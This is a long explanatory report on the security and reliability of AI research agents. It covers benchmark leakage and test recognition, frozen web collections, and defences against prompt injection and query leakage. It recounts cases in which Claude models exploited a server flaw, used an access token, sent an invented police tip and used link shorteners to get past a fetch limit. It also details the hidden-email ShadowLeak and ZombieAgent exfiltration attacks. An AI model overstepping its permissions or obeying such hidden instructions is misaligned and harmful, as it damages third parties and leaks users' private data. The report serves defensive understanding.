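The effect on the score was small. In the multi-agent test, Anthropic found that Opus had reached 11 answers in unintended ways. The unsigned summary attributes nine of these to ordinary leaks and two to Opus recognizing the test. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and ran the 11 questions again. Opus still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong without running them again, which also lowered the score by 0.24 points.

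So the leaks that Anthropic detected explain almost none of Opus's score. Other leaks may have gone undetected, since Anthropic's original method had missed the three single-agent cases. Blocking pages stops only leaks that someone has already found.

The unsigned summary reports that unintended solutions were 3.7 times as common with several agents as with one, and attributes this to the larger number of tokens. This is plausible, because an agent that searches more has more chances to come across a leak. But the evidence for a large multi-agent effect is weak, because the ratio is based on 11 cases against three, and the corrections for Sonnet 4.6 list 11 against nine.

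The two cases in which a model recognised the test matter more for what they imply about other tests. A security test is informative only if the agent behaves as it would in ordinary work, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Artificial questions are easy to recognise, and BrowseComp's are very artificial, since hardly anyone would look for an engineer using clues about a chess title and a school fire.

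### Freezing the web

One remedy is to save a collection of pages and let every agent search only that. Chen and colleagues did this for BrowseComp. OpenAI had published the questions and answers but not the pages that support them, so the team gave both to OpenAI's o3 and used it to find evidence for each clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 returned nothing usable and 137 more because they could not download every page it named, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest, after which 830 of the original 1,266 questions remained.

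A collection of only evidence documents would be too easy to search, so the team added distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team downloaded what Google returned for them. The final collection has 100,195 documents, including an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.

With the documents fixed, Chen and colleagues could change the search tool and leave everything else alone. They compared BM25, a classic method that matches words, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses embeddings to match meaning:

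| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Search-R1 (32 billion parameters) | 3.9% | 10.4% |

These models are long out of date, but comparing the columns is still useful. The better search tool more than doubled the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 needed slightly fewer searches with it. On the live web, a company with a better search engine could gain a similar advantage, and outsiders would probably attribute the higher scores to its model. The model matters too, since o3 with the weaker tool still beat Opus 4 with the stronger one.

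Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly without searching. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the pages, not understanding them. A good search tool alone would not have solved this. When the team used each full question as a single query, even the better tool returned only 14.5% of the evidence documents in its top five results. GPT-5 retrieved 79% of them with the same tool by searching about 22 times per question.

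FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench, which is different from the similarly named DeepResearch Bench, has 91 tasks. It stores up to 100,000 pages for each task, about as many as BrowseComp-Plus has in total.

### What freezing costs

A frozen collection makes results repeatable, but the agent no longer works under the conditions its users face. In BrowseComp-Plus, the collection always contains the evidence for every question, and the distractors are pages that Google returned for parts of the same questions. On the real web, the evidence may be missing. C publishes no prices, for example, and a good agent has to work out when to stop looking for them.

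The team dropped a question if neither o3 nor the students could assemble the evidence, which may also distort the results by favouring facts that o3 could find. In the main experiments, agents saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

The size of the document collection also matters, probably more than Chen and colleagues conclude. They added educational web pages to bring the collection to 9,771,311 documents. (They call this a tenfold increase, but by their own figures it is nearly a hundredfold.) They tested only two weak models on the larger collection. The better search tool still led with both, but its advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 with Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 with Search-R1. An experiment on a small collection can therefore show which tool is better but overstate its advantage.

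*CORE* (2026), a November paper on search agents, uses BrowseComp-Plus and two later versions with much larger document collections. One is BrowseComp-Wikipedia, which Yang and colleagues created. *CORE* pairs its 232 questions with about 6.1 million English Wikipedia articles saved in November 2023. The other takes questions from BrowseComp-Plus and searches ClimbMix, a web collection of 553 million documents. ClimbMix was not built around the benchmark, so its irrelevant pages should resemble ordinary web clutter more closely.

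None of this stops a model from memorising published answers during training. Freezing the collection also keeps out new marketing pages, edited forum threads and anything else a stranger might add, which removes much of what makes research agents vulnerable. Researchers can test the effect of one misleading page by adding it to a frozen collection and running the same agent with and without it. On the live web, it would be hard to tell whether the page or some other change had altered the result.

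### Tests that affected real websites

Live tests can also affect uninvolved people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

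Park's Korean-language summary for the PyTorchKR forum (2026) lists where each kind of action occurred:

| What Claude did | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA, LABBench2 and internal evaluations |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | OSWorld, Odysseys and internal use |
| Worked around a token or fee to reach data | Humanity's Last Exam and internal use |
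| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool | First discovered internally |

The first category clearly includes research tasks, because BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA both test how well an agent finds information on the web. In Park's example, Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis that needed a public tool on a university's server. When the tool returned an error, the model exploited a flaw in the server to run the calculation there. The case from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, also resembles research. Claude Mythos 5 was looking for map data from a local government and found an access token that let it query the server directly. The form submissions are less like research. In one, a Claude model sent an invented tip about unsolved murders to a police website.

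Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. BrowseComp is supposed to measure persistence too. It gives a correct answer the same credit whether the agent found it by patient searching or by getting past a barrier, so readers can't tell from the score alone which the agent did.

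The link-shortening cases also matter for the security of private data. Claude used link shorteners to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, and that limit resembles the restrictions on addresses that OpenAI uses against exfiltration. Claude was only trying to finish its task, but a model that can get around such a limit for a harmless reason might also do so when an attacker instructs it to.

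Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. It had used the live web partly because searches for obscure information are hard to simulate, and partly to keep its scores comparable with those of other developers, who did the same. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about what the model was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures. But users often give vague instructions too, so better-written tests would not solve the problem in ordinary use.

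Saved pages would have protected the university and the police, because a stored copy of a website cannot run a command or accept a form. But Claude would then have had no chance to send a command or submit a form, and Anthropic might have learned about the behaviour only after customers encountered it.

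## ShadowLeak: hidden instructions in an email that sent private data out

In the case known as ShadowLeak, researchers at the security company Radware got ChatGPT's deep research to send private information from a user's mailbox to a server they chose. They set out to misuse the agent, whereas nobody was attacking Claude when it ran commands on a university's server or sent a false tip to the police.

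In the demonstration described in Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the user had connected Gmail to ChatGPT and allowed the agent to search the web. The mailbox held a genuine message from human resources with an employee's name and address. It also held an email from the attacker that looked like routine office business but hid instructions for the agent in text a person would not notice, such as white letters on a white background. A model receives an email's text regardless of its colour, so it reads hidden passages like any others.

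The user then asked for deep research on the day's emails. The agent read both messages, followed the hidden instructions, and used its browsing tool to open a web address that carried the employee's details to the attacker's server. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user never had to open the attacker's email or click a link.

Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a service that passes such reports to companies, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware. OpenAI acknowledged the report and marked it resolved on September 3, and Radware published its findings on September 18.

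The attack took several attempts to develop because the agent refused plain requests to send data and treated the attacker's address as suspicious. But it displayed part of its reasoning, which helped the researchers work out why their attempts failed. Radware says its final version succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes part of what is clearly the same email and reports a 50% success rate. Neither company gives the number of trials, and they may have tested different versions. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because even at 50%, three independent research runs would give a seven-in-eight chance of at least one leak, and sending the email to a thousand employees costs almost nothing.

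The attack's success is surprising because OpenAI said in its February 2025 system card that deep research could not open arbitrary addresses or construct its own, but Radware found no comparable limit on where the agent could send a request. Neither company explains the discrepancy. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule when it added connectors, or the rule may not have covered every tool.

### Why the victim's company saw nothing

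The request to the attacker's server came from OpenAI's computers and never passed through the user's laptop or the company's network, so the company's usual defences could not inspect it. A gateway that blocks suspicious websites checks only the traffic that employees' machines send, and monitoring software on a laptop records only what happens on that laptop.

Earlier attacks were easier to stop. In EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, data leaked when the assistant displayed attacker-controlled content, such as an image, on the user's screen. The user's own software made the outgoing request, so the user's company had a chance to block it. Developers also often restrict which sites an assistant may load images from. ShadowLeak avoided both obstacles because the agent made the request itself.

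Radware saw no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. That is only mildly reassuring, since the researchers also say the attack leaves no evidence on the customer's network. OpenAI's own logs would be the best place to look, but its statement to The Record doesn't mention a search for past leaks.

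Radware demonstrated the attack only with Gmail. It argues that the same pattern would work with any connector that brings in text, including shared documents, calendar invitations and chat messages.

### Three capabilities in one agent

Two days before Radware filed its report, Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is exposed to this kind of theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world.

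Removing any one of the three would stop the theft. An agent with no private data has nothing to leak, one that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions, and one with no outward channel cannot send the data. But the bicycle analyst wants an agent with all three, one that reads the company's memos and the suppliers' websites and searches for whatever it finds missing. Even if the agent could not open web pages, its search queries would go to an outside company. Those queries can reveal private facts even if the agent reads no text from an attacker, as the section on MosaicLeaks describes.

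### ZombieAgent and later cases

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as supplied. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a second attack that leaked data without breaking that rule. Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, and Radware (2026) made the attack public on January 8.

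ZombieAgent affected ordinary ChatGPT conversations as well as research. It could also persist through ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one chat to the next. If a user shared a file containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT could store them in its memory and keep leaking data in later conversations. OpenAI had restricted the use of memory together with connectors, but the restriction had a gap. Radware also showed that an attacker could alter a medical history stored in the memory so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

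ZombieAgent could also spread from one victim to others. In Radware's demonstration, ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the victim's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious message to those people. ShadowLeak, by contrast, could steal data only when somebody asked for research on a mailbox that held the attacker's email.

Other companies' agents have had similar flaws. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that exposed customer records through Salesforce's agents. The data left through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A safeguard that checks only which pages an agent opens could miss this, because a computer looks up a website's name before it loads the page.

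On December 5, 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three related methods, together called ReLeak. The headline calls ReLeak a "campaign", but a working attack is not in itself evidence that anyone has lost data.

### How common injected instructions are

Unlike a malicious email, which goes to people the attacker chooses, instructions on a public web page can reach any agent that reads it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for such instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about them. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

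The sites' own operators had placed 81% of the injections, and comments and other user posts accounted for less than 2%. The injections were concentrated on only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). The rate was lower on the most popular sites, so a research agent that reads mainly well-known sites would probably encounter fewer injections than the average suggests.

To study what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two services that scan internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. An injection with several purposes counts more than once in this table:

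| Purpose | Injections | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Make the model produce nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | Forbid AI systems to reuse a biography or article |
| Detecting AI | 3,096 | Get an automated visitor to reveal itself |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace the task with another one |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Recommend a product or give a good review |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal the model's instructions or other secrets |

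Most of these injections come from a conflict between website owners and the programs that collect their pages. The promotional ones are a more immediate concern for someone using a research agent, because they are meant to change what an AI system recommends.

The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models 100 of the pages in four formats and asked for a summary of each, for a total of 5,200 runs. Commercial closed models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 runs. Small open models were the most vulnerable, following it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. In six runs a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so these rates do not show how often a complete research agent would leak data.

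Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a similar search of Common Crawl. Google also found few attempts at data theft and little sophistication, and said attackers were not yet making much use of the techniques that researchers published in 2025. It did find 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it gives no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way.

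Both scans started from known phrases, so they would probably miss an injection that reads like ordinary office correspondence, as ShadowLeak's did. Neither scan covered private mailboxes. The low rate on the public web suggests that agents seldom meet injections there by chance, but it is little help in estimating the risk to a company that an attacker has targeted.

### Training and detection

The most direct defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in its sources. OpenAI's system card reports tests of deep research against attacks meant, for example, to make it recommend a website or end its answer with the word "hacked". Before OpenAI added its protections, 30 of 986 text attacks succeeded, compared with 1 of 985 afterwards. In a smaller multimodal test, the number fell from 18 of 161 to 1 of 181.

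None of the listed attacks tried to steal data, and OpenAI warned that some real attacks would be more advanced than its tests. Less than four months later, Radware had a more advanced attack. The training still helped, since it stopped Radware's first attempts, and OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. But a low success rate on a fixed set of simple attacks is weak evidence of how well the model resists an attacker who can keep trying.

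A detector, which some vendors call an AI firewall, scans incoming text for malicious instructions before the agent reads it. OpenAI says such systems usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting a well-disguised instruction is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. To recognise Radware's email as malicious, a detector might have had to know that the company had no such office procedure.

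Stripping out invisible text before an agent reads an email is simpler, and Radware recommends it. This would stop some attacks, but an attacker could leave the instructions visible and count on the user not reading the message. Converting a page to plain text without removing the hidden passages can make an attack more likely to succeed. In Khodayari and colleagues' test, models followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text but only 1.1% in HTML, the code of a web page, which contains clues that a passage is hidden. Part of the difference arose because the longer HTML pages exceeded some models' limits and produced no usable answer.

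Radware has more confidence in monitoring an agent's behaviour and blocking actions that do not fit the user's request, though it sells protection for AI agents and so has an interest in recommending this. Such monitoring should be easier for an agent with a narrow job. A research agent constantly opens unfamiliar websites, and a visit to an attacker's server may look much like a visit to a small supplier's website.

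*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) classifies defences like these as heuristic, meaning that they make attacks harder but don't guarantee protection. It cites *The attacker moves second*, a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and colleagues, which found that adaptive attacks could bypass published defences. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the attack to suit the defence until it gets through. Radware's researchers did something similar by hand when they studied why each attempt had failed. A defence can therefore score very well against old attacks and still give much less protection than its score suggests.

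### Deciding the steps before reading

Some researchers instead assume that anything a model reads may mislead it, and they limit what a misled model can do. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only fill in values that the program needs.

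Suppose the analyst asks an assistant to find the delivery date in supplier B's latest email and enter it in her calendar. The program finds the email, extracts the date, and creates the calendar entry. Hidden text in the email might cause the second model to return the wrong date, but it cannot add a step that sends her memos to a stranger.

FIDES, by Manuel Costa and colleagues (2025), tracks where information came from and labels it by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Ordinary software checks these labels before the agent acts. A company could use such a system to block any outgoing request that contains information from a mailbox, even if an email had persuaded the agent to make it.

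These guarantees suit tasks whose steps are known in advance. Luo and colleagues stress that in research, later queries depend on what the agent has already read. The magazine article, for example, prompted the search for the certificate of B's new plant. If the planning model read that article, it would also be exposed to anything an attacker had hidden there.

Parts of the approach could still help. A developer could let the agent research the web first, then cut off its internet access before it opens the private memos. Instructions from a web page might still affect how the agent used the memos, but the agent could not send their contents anywhere itself. The report would also have to load no outside images, or it could leak data the way EchoLeak did. However, the agent could not follow up on anything it learned from the memos. If a memo mentioned a fourth supplier, the analyst would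 have to start a new search.

### Hiding the untrusted parts of a page

In July 2026, Nikolić and colleagues proposed a defence for web agents that keeps more of their flexibility. Their software replaces the untrusted parts of a page, such as reviews and comments, with labelled placeholders. The agent sees the layout and the site owner's text, and plans its next action as usual. If it needs information from a hidden part, it sends a question to a separate model that reads the passage. That model can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so its answer cannot contain a planted instruction.

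Researchers tested three agents on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites. The agents did about as well with the defence as without it, but the typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. In a separate security test, all of the attacks in a strengthened set failed.

The tests on GitLab, a real site where programmers collaborate, more closely resemble research. Agents could still do most of 41 types of task, but they could not report what new feature a user had requested, because the answer requires free text. The team restored full performance by allowing text answers that the user approves first. Users can approve an occasional sentence this way, but the method is hardly practical for a report that draws on a hundred pages.

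The restricted answers also help only with questions the agent has thought to ask. It could ask how many weeks a rider waited for a battery from B and receive the number fourteen, but it would not ask whether B had changed plants unless something had suggested it. Much of the value of research lies in such unexpected details, which usually come as free text.

Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the site's owner is honest, which is reasonable for a hotel-booking site with guest reviews. But the owner of supplier C's website is the party most likely to mislead the analyst, and in a mailbox almost all the text comes from other people. Even on an honest site, somebody has to mark which parts are untrusted. When a language model did this from the page's structure alone, it missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab.

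Both this defence and CaMeL protect the agent's actions better than they protect the accuracy of its information. If C's page falsely gives a delivery time of "four weeks", either system can return that as a valid value. The section on WARP covers manipulation that contains no instructions.

### OpenAI's safeguards in late 2026

OpenAI now designs ChatGPT assuming that some injections will succeed. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to detect every lie. For ChatGPT, the cap corresponds to a check on the data leaving the system.

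OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how this works for web addresses. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public pages and has no access to users' conversations. Before an agent opens an address, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. If it is there, the agent may open it automatically, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or asks the user for permission.

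OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted websites, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link could start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's server. The exact-address check should block a request like ShadowLeak's, because no public index would contain an address with that employee's details.

In March, OpenAI said that its safeguard, Safe Url, covers both searches and page visits in deep research. If the software detects that the agent is about to pass information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Searches are harder to protect than page visits, because a useful query nearly always contains something from the user's request. OpenAI acknowledges that frequent warnings teach people to click through them.

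OpenAI introduced a first version of the check in December 2023 without making clear how it decided which addresses were safe, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The blog's author later found ways around it and places where it was missing, such as the macOS and iOS apps. The current design is easier to reason about, but OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. A page whose address passes the check can still contain false claims or hidden instructions.

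For people who need more protection, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's contact with outside systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for organisations such as large companies and schools, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. Lockdown Mode restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

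As of early December, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that injections can still reach the model through stored pages and uploaded files and make its answers wrong. The setting does not guarantee that data won't leak. In organisation-managed workspaces, it does not automatically switch off every connected app, so administrators must decide which to allow.

Lockdown Mode, the strictest protection in ChatGPT, also disables deep research completely. OpenAI says it turns a feature off when it cannot give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety".

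## MosaicLeaks: private documents revealed by search queries

ShadowLeak depended on an email with hidden instructions. A research agent can also give away private information while doing exactly what the user asked, because it bases its search queries on what it has read. Suppose the analyst's agent has gone through the company's memos and then sends three queries to a web search engine:

- "Supplier A battery pack contract early termination"
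- "Supplier B capacity for an order of 40,000 packs"
- "cargo bicycles launching in March"

Any customer of A might send the first query, any large buyer the second, and a trade journalist the third. But someone who sees all three come from one bicycle maker can guess that it plans to drop A, buy 40,000 packs from B and launch a cargo model in March. That information would be useful to supplier A and to competitors. Researchers use the term "mosaic effect" when pieces of information that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together.

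Luo and colleagues treat a search company or relay as a passive observer, which sees the agent's queries but changes nothing the agent reads, so defences against prompt injection have nothing to detect.

### How MosaicLeaks measures leaks

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested how much an observer can learn this way. The team, mostly from the business software company ServiceNow, built 1,001 research tasks that link private documents from three fictional companies to public web pages from the stored collection in BrowseComp-Plus.

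Each task is a chain of two to seven questions, in which later questions depend on earlier answers. In one example, the agent first has to find out how much online traffic grew in 2020 at Lee's Market, a fictional grocery company. An internal document gives the figure as 15%. The agent then has to find the year in which Instagram's content share was 15%, which is on the web. If it searches for "Instagram 15% content share" after two searches about Lee's Market's traffic in 2020, an observer can connect the 15% to the company's traffic that year.

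The observer in the experiment is a language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, that receives only the agent's web queries. It tries to infer three things:

- **Intent:** which questions the agent is researching.
- **Answers:** the answers to specific questions about the private documents, such as how much Lee's Market's traffic grew. The observer receives these questions as prompts.
- **Claims:** true statements about the company's private information, which the observer has to come up with unprompted.

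Leaked claims are the most serious, because the observer works out unaided what the queries reveal. The test for answers somewhat overstates the danger, since a real observer would not have a list of the right questions.

Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke leaks. They had a model write the web questions, told it to favour questions that would draw private data into a search, and discarded any whose trial searches did not contain the linking fact. The results therefore apply to research that depends heavily on private details, and ordinary research would probably leak less often.

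### Leakage by model

Gurung and colleagues tested six open models. The overall figure in this table is the share of tasks in which the observer recovered an answer or a claim. It includes partial matches, so it can exceed the sum of the separate figures for answers and claims.

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Overall leakage | Intent | Answers | Claims | Overall leakage with a privacy instruction |
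|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 25.5% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 9.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

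Luo and colleagues conclude that better agents tend to leak more because they pack more context into their queries. The first five rows fit that pattern perfectly, but Gemma4-31B, in the last row, solved the most tasks and had the lowest overall leakage. The pattern in the other rows may arise partly because an agent cannot reveal a private figure it failed to find. With only six models, the safest conclusion is that leaking often accompanies success but is not necessary for it.

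The privacy instruction was a short note in the agent's prompt warning that people outside the company might see its web searches. It helped Gemma4-31B a lot, helped three other models moderately, and made little or no difference to the remaining two. The agents mostly responded by searching the web less rather than by wording their queries more carefully.

### Training an agent to search discreetly

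Reinforcement learning can increase leakage. When Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only to succeed at the tasks, the share it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but overall leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model sent 7.4 web queries per task instead of 3.8, so the observer had more queries to draw on.

The team then added a penalty for revealing queries. Running the full observer throughout training would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to estimate *P*, the probability that a set of queries leaks private information. The agent sends its queries in batches, and each new batch has two possible costs:

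*direct cost* = max(0, *P*(new) − 0.5)

*mosaic cost* = max(0, *P*(all) − max(*P*(earlier), 0.5))

"Earlier" means the batches the agent has already sent for the current question and the one before it, and "all" means those batches plus the new one. Training subtracts the larger of the two penalties from the agent's reward. Suppose the query about 40,000 packs has a *P* of 0.3 alone, the earlier queries have 0.4, and all of them together have 0.85. The direct penalty is 0, but the mosaic penalty is 0.35, because combining the new query with the earlier ones raises *P*.

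The penalty is at most 0.5, while a search that finds the right document earns 1.25. A revealing query that finds the document therefore still scores higher than a discreet one that does not, and a discreet query that finds it scores highest. This is probably why the agent kept searching.

When trained with the penalty, the model solved 58.1% of the tasks and leaked in 6.5%. It sent more web queries than the untrained model, so the improvement must come from how the queries were worded. In one task about MediConn, a fictional healthcare company, the untrained model searched for the company's name together with its cloud migration and the relevant quarter. The model trained with the penalty searched for cloud migration trends in healthcare, and the observer learned nothing private.

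Both costs contribute. Using only the direct cost left leakage at 15.1%, and penalising only what queries reveal in combination left it at 14.5%.

The measured leak rate depends on which model acts as the observer. The estimates of *P* came from a model trained on StepFun's judgments, and StepFun was also the observer in the main test. Gurung and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, which had played no part in the training. On the same query logs, Opus found leaks in 52.0% of runs by the untrained model and 14.3% of runs by the model trained with the penalty. So most of the benefit remains, although Opus, a stronger observer, found about twice as many leaks as StepFun did.

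After training, Opus could still infer the agent's intent in 75.7% of the runs, down from 96.3%. The penalty covered only answers and claims, and it hides figures much better than the subject of the research. It would do little to protect the bicycle maker if the secret is that it wants to replace supplier A.

The team also trained two other small models, Gemma-3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. Both leaked far less after training with the penalty than after training for success alone, and both solved more tasks. But the untrained Gemma-3-4B leaked in only 0.7% of tasks, compared with 3.7% after training with the penalty. It leaked so little mainly because it hardly searched the web, and it solved only 7.4% of the tasks.

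These experiments used short answers rather than full reports. A commercial agent that sends dozens of queries for one report would give an observer a much longer log.

### What the list of visited websites reveals

Some organisations run research agents on their own machines to keep their documents away from AI companies. The agent's web traffic then leaves from their own network. Encryption hides the queries and page contents, but an internet provider can usually still see which websites a computer contacts. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tried to work out users' requests from the list of websites alone.

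The researchers ran the open-source agent GPT Researcher, which visited about 65 to 78 websites per request. They then showed GPT-4o five example requests with the lists of sites visited, and asked it to reconstruct 20 other requests from their lists. A judge model scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.77 for the purpose of the request, 0.735 for the kind of source it needed, and 0.52 for its specific subject.

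These are similarity scores, so they do not mean that the observer recovered 77% of the requests. On a different set of 20 requests, the scores for purpose and subject were only 0.585 and 0.43. For example, an internet provider could often tell that someone was comparing medical treatments, but would be less sure which ones. Adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve the results.

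An observer who watches for longer learns more about the user. Jeong and colleagues took profiles of fictional people, each with 32 traits, from an existing dataset and simulated a week of research for them. For most people, the observer inferred 12 to 14 traits with a similarity above 0.7, and the most it inferred for anyone was 19. Health insurance status scored 0.98 and employment status 0.88. Real users would probably be harder to profile, because GPT-4o wrote the simulated requests to reflect selected traits. For some traits, such as veteran status, always guessing the most common answer would also do well.

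The team tested two kinds of protection. The first ran decoy requests on related subjects alongside the real one. A single decoy lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it to 0.565. Each decoy is a complete research run, so using five would make the work roughly six times as expensive. Shuffling the real and decoy visits together raised the scores to 0.725 with one decoy and 0.65 with five, although it should have confused the observer further. The test used only 20 requests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

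The other protection was to use fewer websites. Cutting the list to a tenth also lowered the score for purpose to 0.61, and a model rated the reports practically as helpful as before (8.54 instead of 8.55). That rating may not reflect missing content, since DeepResearch Bench II showed that a well-presented report can lack much of what an expert would include. Jeong and colleagues also suggest relying more on large general sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, because visiting them reveals little about the user's subject. Both consist of user-generated content, so this would increase the agent's exposure to poisoning.

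Jeong and colleagues consider network-level protection, such as a virtual private network (VPN), the only robust safeguard, but they did not test one. A VPN hides the list of sites from the internet provider but reveals it to the VPN company.

With a hosted product such as ChatGPT, the user's internet provider sees only a connection to the AI company, which visits the websites from its own servers. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a paper on agents' network traffic, describes an earlier attack on such connections that inferred the words of a conversation from the sizes of encrypted data packets. Several AI companies have since made that attack ineffective by padding their traffic or sending words in groups.

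### How well agents combine private and public sources

A company that restricts its agent's searches needs to know how much useful work this prevents. *DRBench* (2025), ServiceNow's benchmark for this kind of research, is the source of the private documents in MosaicLeaks. It has 100 tasks in ten areas of business, such as sales and compliance. In one task, an agent has to explain how Lee's Market could use FSMA 204, a US rule on tracing food, to improve safety and customer trust.

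Language models generated the companies, their documents and the facts to be found, and human annotators checked the results. The benchmark has 1,093 relevant facts across its tasks. Most are in private emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides, mixed with irrelevant text and plausible but useless facts called distractors. Each task also requires information from a public web page.

Agents receive four scores. Recall is the share of the relevant facts that appear in the report. Distractor avoidance falls when the report includes the useless facts. Factuality is the share of statements that the cited sources support. The fourth score is a judge model's rating of the report's quality. To stop agents from copying whole files into their reports, the judge counts at most five more statements than there are relevant facts.

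In this comparison, the agents received the private files directly:

| Agent | Recall | Factuality | Distractor avoidance | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5) | 42.0 | 83.6 | 96.9 | 93.0 |
| Gemini | 40.9 | 81.3 | 96.4 | 91.5 |
| ServiceNow's agent (GPT-5, detailed planning) | 39.7 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| Perplexity | 34.2 | 76.1 | 96.1 | 87.4 |

All four wrote good reports but left out more than half of the relevant facts. GPT-5 has several successors, which would probably do better. When ServiceNow's agent had to find the files through email, chat and storage programs, its recall fell by about two points with GPT-5 and by eight with the weaker DeepSeek-V3.1 and no detailed planning.

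ServiceNow's agent did worse at web research. It failed to find the public information that the tasks needed, whichever model ServiceNow tried. For the question about FSMA 204, it searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" and never looked up the rule itself. Such vague queries reveal little private information, but they also turn up little useful information. The agent could have searched for FSMA 204 by name without losing any privacy, because it is a public rule. DRBench does not score privacy, so an agent can score well even if its queries reveal private information.

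### What the protections cost

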